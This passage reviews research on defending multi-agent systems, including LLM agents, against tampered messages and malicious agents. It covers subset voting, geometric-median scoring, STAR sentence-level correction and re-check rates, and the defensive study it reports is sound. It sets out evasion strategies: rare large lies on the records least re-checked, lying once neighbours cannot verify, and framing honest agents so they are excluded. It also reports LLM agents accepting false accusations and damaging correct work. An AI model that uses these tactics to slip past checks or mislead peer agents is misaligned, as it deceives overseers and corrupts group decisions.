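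Suppose B receives nine reports on whether a shared network is quiet enough for a repair, and the tamperer has rewritten two of them. The table shows how many subsets of the nine contain at least one rewritten report.

| Reports in each subset | Subsets | With an altered report | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | 84 | 49 | 35 |

With pairs, the tamperer can influence at most 15 votes, so any action with 16 or more votes has the support of at least one clean pair. Sun and colleagues prove this guarantee, but it doesn't ensure that the action is right, because a clean pair can also be wrong. For B to be sure that the tampering hasn't changed the result, at least 19 of the 21 clean pairs must choose the same action. If only 18 do, the other three and the tamperer's 15 can produce a tie.

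With subsets of three, most votes include an altered report, so the tamperer can outvote the clean votes. Smaller subsets are safer but give the agent less information for each decision.

Sun and colleagues tested pairs in two simulated tasks, one with nine agents searching for food and one with ten distributors managing stock. The protected agents earned about as much with one or two altered messages as with none. Unprotected agents sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated.

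Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, found that the subset method performed badly in their three tasks even without an attack, because a consensus rule discards anything that only one sender knows. Their own method keeps every message but weights it by how well it fits the receiver's observations. For instance, a message that places a target at a spot the agent has just searched should get little weight. They acknowledge that the weights become unreliable when messages carry unique information, since the receiver has nothing to compare them with.

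That limit rules out both methods for the basic repair, where only A knows its plan.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Each agent rates its neighbours' answers, filters them and refines its own answer over several rounds. The tasks have answers that can be checked objectively.

### Combining scores so that a few bad ones count for little

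*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) divides the work between agents that write answers and agents that evaluate them. Each evaluator scores every answer out of 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. A program then combines the evaluators' scores, and the answer with the highest combined score wins.

The program uses the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. A score's pull on the geometric median doesn't depend on how far away it is, so a dishonest evaluator gains little by giving an extreme score. In one example with eight honest evaluators and one dishonest one, the dishonest evaluator gave the best answer 0 out of 100. This would have lowered the answer's average to 79, but its combined score was 88.

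Jo and Park then added more dishonest evaluators to this example. The method still chose a correct answer with six of them, but with seven it chose the dishonest answer, even though the eight honest evaluators were a majority. Jo and Park warn that disagreement among honest evaluators gives dishonest ones more influence over the result.

Based on the published scores, a plain average would have failed with six dishonest evaluators, so the geometric median tolerated only one more than the average did in this case. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 already provided much of the protection.

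On 100 difficult exam questions, the system chose a correct answer 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two voting methods. Jo and Park didn't run those methods in full, but assumed which answer each vote would accept. Their dishonest answers were also easy to recognise, because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) makes the same objection to tests of other defences, arguing that a low attack success rate may only mean the attackers were easy to distinguish from honest agents.

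### Checking sentence by sentence

A message can be mostly true and contain one damaging falsehood. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (May 2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, describe a system called STAR that checks each sentence separately. After each round of discussion, it works as follows:

1. A language model labels every sentence true or false, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, and writes a correction for each false sentence.
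2. A program adds up the confidence values of an agent's false sentences to get the agent's suspicion score.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the other agents receive a corrected version of the message, which includes the reason for each correction.
4. The program leaves suspect agents out of the final vote.

The researchers tested groups of five agents, two of them malicious, that discussed each question for three rounds and then voted. They used 400 questions from each of three sets and repeated the test with three models. In half of the tests, the malicious agents watched each other's messages and chose whether to back an ally's argument or try a new one. This cooperation lowered the unprotected groups' success rate from 35.7% to 30.3%.

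Luo and colleagues also tested STAR with one of its two responses switched off. The table shows their results averaged over all models, question sets and attacks.

| Response to suspect agents | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| None | 33.0% |
| Exclude them from the vote | 45.0% |
| Correct their messages | 63.8% |
| Both | 69.8% |

Correcting messages helped far more than excluding agents. By the time of the vote, the honest agents may already have accepted a falsehood, and removing the agent that introduced it doesn't correct them. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim, and an average of 82% to 100% of agents, depending on the layout, ended up relying on it. A program that traced claims from message to message and intervened when needed prevented this in at least 89% of runs.

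STAR roughly doubled the number of tokens used. It also adds up the suspicion scores of a message's sentences, so a long honest message with three doubtful sentences at 0.4 each scores 1.2, more than a short message with one certain lie. Luo and colleagues report that STAR caught over 70% of the malicious agents, but they don't report how many honest agents it wrongly flagged.

STAR can also correct only claims that its checking model is able to judge, which again leaves out A's plan.

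### Why rare lies are hard to catch

When nobody can judge a claim by reading it, someone has to check it against the world, which takes time or money. Anand and Pappas studied how much checking is enough in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (October 2026). In their simulation, four robots survey a grid of 36 cells and share a map, but one robot is compromised and may record false values. Each robot can take 14 measurements. Nine per robot would cover the grid, so each has about five left to re-check cells its neighbours have measured. If two measurements of a cell differ by too much, the robots raise an alarm and drop the cell from the map. The threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate when both robots are honest.

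If a neighbour re-checks each record with probability q, and a re-check always exposes a large lie, the chance of catching at least one of n lies is

> 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This assumes the re-checks are independent. If a re-check exposes a lie only with probability d, q becomes q × d. The table uses a rate of 10% and the two rates that Anand and Pappas measured in teams without a compromised robot.

| Records re-checked | Lies before a 95% chance of catching one | Lies that survive for each one caught |
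|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 35% (robots following a fixed program) | 7 | 1.9 |
| 72% (robots run by a language model) | 3 | 0.4 |

Raising the re-check rate from 35% to 72% cuts the number of surviving lies per caught lie by a factor of nearly five. But no rate short of 100% guarantees catching a lie told only once. Suppose the engineers at the data centres phone each other to confirm the plan on a random 20% of nights. They would have a 67% chance of catching an intruder that alters five messages, but only a 20% chance if it alters a single message on the night that matters.

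The size of the lies matters too. Anand and Pappas assume that the attacker wants to keep the expected number of extra alarms below some limit. A medium-sized lie is almost as likely as a huge one to raise an alarm if someone re-checks it, but does less damage if nobody does. The attacker therefore does best with rare lies of the largest possible size, on the records least likely to be re-checked. Many small errors hidden in the measurement noise work better only when neighbours re-check more than about 89% of records, a threshold that depends on the noise, the range of values and the false-alarm rate. A lie that swaps "go" and "hold" can't be small, so every alteration in the repair is a large one.

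Anand and Pappas ran this attack against both kinds of team. Cell values ranged from 0 to 100, and the table shows the total error the compromised robot added to the map.

| Extra alarms the attacker allowed itself | Error, programmed team | Error, language-model team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 59 |
| 1 | 118 | 65 |
| 2 | 278 | 99 |

The language-model team, which ran on the small model Qwen3-8B, re-checked more and was harmed less by the attack. It also made the attacker exceed its budget every time, partly because two neighbours sometimes re-checked the same false message.

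However, a designer can't count on that level of checking. Given the same prompt, individual language-model robots re-checked from 1 to 13 records. They also re-checked extreme false values about as often as honest records (68% versus 62%, a difference that could be chance).

When a language model played the attacker, it told about 12 lies in each survey and caused at least ten extra alarms, whatever budget the researchers gave it. It chose the right kind of lie but used it too often.

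An attacker can also wait to lie until its neighbours have used up their measurements and can no longer check what it says. Anand and Pappas propose a deadline for new records, with some re-checks reserved for afterwards. Suppose the neighbours have ten unconfirmed records and want each to have at least an 80% chance of a re-check. By Anand and Pappas's formula, 16 random re-checks are enough. If the neighbours divided the records between them, they would need only eight, as long as the attacker couldn't predict which eight. The experiments did not test the proposal.

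Another way to save effort is to concentrate checks on the most important agents. *MAS-Shield* (2025) reports that this cut the resources used for checking by over 70%. This is sensible if the other agents can do little harm, but an attacker that knows how the checks are allocated will lie where they are rare.

### When no test on content can work

B can't detect some tampering from the messages alone. Suppose that over 30 nights A sends "go" ten times and "hold" twenty times, in no particular order. If a tamperer reversed every message, B would notice because it would receive "go" on twenty nights. But if the tamperer changed all ten "go" messages to "hold" and a random ten of the "hold" messages to "go", B would receive the usual ten "go" messages and twenty "hold" messages, even though two-thirds of the 30 messages were false.

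The proportions come from an example in *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), which studies attacks on what a trained agent observes. Any test must rely on a difference between what the agent sees with and without an attack. If the two follow the same probability distribution, no test can do better than guessing, however much data it has.

Attackers can come close to this in practice. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and gave the victim a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate. The detector caught older kinds of attack almost every time but rarely noticed the new ones. Ten people who watched short videos of two of the tasks had the same difficulty. The study was small, and the attacker knew exactly how the simulated systems behaved. A tamperer would need a comparable model of A's messages, which might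 not be hard to get if A runs on a public language model.

Content checks still restrict such a tamperer. To stay hidden, it must keep "go" to one night in three, so it can't make B launch every night.

The result also applies only to the evidence the test uses. If B compares each message with what A did, it detects the tampering at once, because A never launches on a night when B receives "go". A digital signature would expose the tampering before B acts. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise conclude that software detectors may not be enough and that designers should also secure the channels.

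### Who gets the blame

A check that correctly finds a false message doesn't show who made it false. Sun and colleagues note that altered messages are hard to trace because the senders still behave normally. A defence that scores agents, as STAR does, would penalise the honest sender for the alterations. *SAIGuard* (2026) describes a defence tested on both malicious agents and messages altered in transit. Designers worried about tampering should look for tests of this kind.

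A tamperer can get honest agents excluded by altering their messages, just as it can get good routes retired by slowing them. Suppose a group of three honest agents and two compromised ones decides by majority vote and excludes any agent that sends a suspicious message. If the tamperer makes messages from two of the honest agents look suspicious, the group excludes both, and the compromised agents hold the majority.

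Accusing the sender can also backfire. If B tells A that its plan was wrong, A may change a plan that was right. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how language-model agents responded to false accusations of error when they had correct, verified work in front of them. Some accepted the accusation and damaged the work while trying to fix it. A simple rule about evidence suppressed the false confessions, and a safeguard based on a live signal cut the damage by 74%.

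### What to do after an alarm

When tampering is rare, most alarms are false, even with a good check. Suppose B receives "go" on 10,000 nights, and on 1% of them the message is false and A is going to hold. A content check flags 90% of the false messages and 5% of the genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 genuine messages | 495 | 9,405 |
| 100 false messages | 90 | 10 |

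Only 90 of the 585 alarms (15%) are correct. B can respond to an alarm in at least four ways. It can *discount* the message, treating the alarm as evidence rather than proof. It can also *fall back* to holding, *ask again* by having the engineers phone the other centre, or *exclude* A by ignoring its messages from then on.

The table gives the average payoff per agent on nights with an alarm. It assumes that the phone call always reveals A's plan and someone tells A if B excludes it, so that both then hold.

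| Response | If "go" is genuine | If "go" is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, and still launch | 9 | 4 | 8.23 |
| Fall back to holding | 4 | 7 | 4.46 |
| Ask again by phone | 9 | 7 | 8.69, less the cost of the call |
| Exclude A | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |

Holding is by far the worst response here, even though it looks safe, because A usually launches and ends up doing so alone. A fallback is safe only if it does little harm whatever the other agent does. That is another reason to make the repair program stop when it finds no partner.

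An agent that discounts suspicious messages needs a threshold for acting on them, and the right threshold depends on whose payoff counts. After an alarm, B's belief that A will launch is 495/585, or 0.85. A self-interested B would hold, because it needs a belief of at least 7/8 to launch. But the company cares about the agents' combined payoff, which is higher if B launches whenever its belief is above 3/8. At that threshold, and with this check, an alarm should make B hold only if more than about 8% of "go" messages are false.

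Asking again is the best response if the call lowers each agent's score by less than 0.46 points. It also helps to locate the fault. If the engineers at A's centre find "I will not launch" in A's log where B received "I will launch", the fault lies between the two agents. If the log matches what B received, the company should investigate A. The check works only if the tamperer can't reach the second channel or A's log. The company should also limit the number of calls, since a tamperer could trigger an alarm every night to waste the engineers' time.

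Exclusion is harmful mainly because it lasts. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest A that sends a message every night has a 79% chance of at least one alarm in a month, even if nobody tampers with anything. A rule that excludes an agent after a single alarm would therefore soon remove most of the honest agents. Exclusion makes more sense when a tamperer on the channel couldn't have produced the evidence, such as two contradictory orders that both carry A's valid signature. Even then, someone may have stolen A's key, so the company should inspect A's machine before deciding that A is at fault.
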